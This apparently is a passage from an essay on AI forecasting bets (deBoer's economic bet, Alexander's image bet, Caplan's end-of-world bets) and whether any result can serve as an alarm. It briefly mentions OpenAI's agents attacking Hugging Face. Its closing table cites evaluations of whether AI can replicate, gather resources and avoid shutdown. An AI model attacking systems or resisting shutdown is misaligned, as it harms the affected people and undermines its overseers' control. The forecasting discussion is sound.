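The limits in Fredrik deBoer's bet are very wide. GDP could grow 10 percent a year, about five times the usual American rate, without exceeding its limit. The productivity limit is tighter but allows average growth of about 6 percent a year. Productivity grew 2.7 percent in 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), so deBoer would still win if AI more than doubled that rate.

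He wanted wide limits so that a disaster unrelated to AI would not make him lose. In a comment on Kling's *AI and the Economy*, he recalled that one had pushed unemployment to 15 percent only about five years earlier. But limits wide enough to exclude the effects of a pandemic also exclude most of the effects that enthusiasts expect in the first few years.

DeBoer could also lose the bet because of one small occupation. If an "occupational category" can be a single job, such as translator, that job might lose half its workers while the economy stayed normal. zeshen, in *zeshen's Shortform*, would have backed deBoer on every condition except this one. Manifold's traders gave deBoer a 61 percent chance of winning. Seventeen independent conditions, each 97 percent likely to hold, would give him about the same chance, though a severe disruption would probably break several at once. Kling also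 put the chance at about 60 percent, but he expected many or all of the limits to be breached within six to eight years.

According to TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with deBoer, Alexander had proposed ten years instead, and the two had not agreed as of February 18. DeBoer saw the proposal as a retreat from an extravagant claim. The longer period fits the forecast that Alexander published in June, which gives AGI a less than 50% chance of arriving by early 2029. DeBoer was also answering a stronger claim than Alexander had made. TBPN Digest reports that claim as Amodei's prediction that half of all jobs would disappear within a couple of years, whereas Reason describes Amodei's warning as being about entry-level jobs.

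Narrower bets have produced clear results. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet with two people who expected AGI soon. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* records that Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December. Barnett had already said in November 2022 that he would probably lose, and published an account of how his views had changed. This is how a bet ought to work, though losing a bet on early milestones does not show when AGI will arrive.

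In June 2022 Alexander bet that within three years AI would correctly draw at least three of five complicated scenes from written descriptions. He claimed victory that September, but an independent judge disagreed. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) describes how ChatGPT 4o succeeded in June 2025. The bet worked because it had exact prompts and an outside judge, and Alexander's early claim shows how easily a person can mistake a near miss for a win.

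Bets about the largest changes can also take too long to settle to guide present decisions. Bryan Caplan, an economist who expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, has bet against Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on whether AI will dramatically change the world economy. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the deadline as the end of 2044.

Caplan bets against the end of the world by paying the pessimist in advance. He made the first bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Caplan (2026) reports a second, with Greg Colburn, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Caplan paid Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by January 1, 2030. Ignoring interest, Colburn can expect to profit only if he puts the chance of the end above 50 percent. But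 $250 is too small a stake to show that he believes this.

The stock market allows much larger bets. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, says people who worry about AI have mostly advised him to buy shares, for example in Nvidia. People who fear AI and people who welcome it make the same investments because both expect it to be powerful. Share prices could in principle test that expectation against the skeptics' view, but a rise in Nvidia's shares may show only that companies are buying more chips.

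### Whether any result can serve as an alarm

Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that people should not expect an agreed signal before AGI arrives. In his view, a fire alarm both alerts people to a fire and lets them know that everyone else has been alerted, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He cited a psychology experiment in which people were much less likely to report smoke in a room when others sat calmly beside them. He thought people would similarly respond to each advance in AI by waiting for somebody else to react.

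The following nine years mostly support Yudkowsky. AI has repeatedly passed tests that people once considered decisive, and each time some observers saw a warning and others saw a narrow success. In October 2026 Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker were still exchanging open letters about whether AI was dangerous, and *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonorable. Rosenberg and colleagues provide more systematic support for Yudkowsky's social explanation, since both of their groups would have learned most from seeing their own peers change their minds.

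In his conversation with Cotra, Narayanan argued that dangers will probably grow gradually and that better measurement can reveal them in time. If no warning comes, he said, the most likely reason is that people did not measure the right things. Cotra asked him to imagine a trial in which AI taught high-school students to make smallpox. He hoped regular testing would show AI approaching that ability long before such a result. If the result still came as a surprise, he could accept some form of pause, provided the evidence was strong and attackers could not simply switch to an open model.

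Narayanan said that evidence from cybersecurity could convince him that some AI abilities are too dangerous to develop without preparation. He would look for signs that the balance shifts toward attackers as AI improves. The American defense research agency DARPA ran a two-year contest, ending in 2016, in which automated systems attacked and defended computer networks. Narayanan knew of no repeat. He wanted such contests to run continually so that people could see how the balance was changing.

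The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows why he wants this evidence. A single successful attack is weak evidence of whether defenders are falling behind. The incident didn't alarm everyone, but it alarmed Amodei enough that he called for companies to pace their work.

Narayanan has a good answer to the claim that warning signs will be missing, but Yudkowsky's main concern was that people would not act on them together. Better tests can help with that only if people say beforehand which results would change their minds. The METR pilot suggests that some skeptics would respond to a strong enough test of AI research, but it doesn't suggest that they would then agree about its social effects. The table lists the observations that would be most informative. Some of the thresholds are derived from published forecasts rather than set by the forecasters.

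| Observation | Whom it would move | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | Superforecasters, toward faster AI progress | Not met; reviewers rejected two shorter attempts |
| Skills from games or simulations carry over to messy real work | Narayanan | Little evidence, and no agreed test |
| An agent does everyday jobs dependably, even if slowly and at high cost | Narayanan | Not met |
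| AI leads teams and handles money inside AI companies | Narayanan | Partly met in research, always with people involved |
| Strong AGI is in use by late 2035 | Narayanan and Kapoor | Not met |
| AI makes programmers at AI companies only 3 times as fast in August 2027 | Kokotajlo, toward later dates | Not yet due |
| 2027 ends without AI that can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs | Alexander, toward later dates | Not yet due |
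| AI makes a scientific discovery independently before 2029 | Both camps, toward faster gains in ability | Close in mathematics, disputed elsewhere |
| By 2030, no evaluator has found that AI can replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown | People concerned about catastrophe, toward less worry | Open |
| Unemployment passes 18 percent, or productivity rises more than 20 percent in three years | deBoer | No sign of either |
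| Attackers gain on defenders as AI improves | Narayanan, toward restraint in AI development | No regular measurement |
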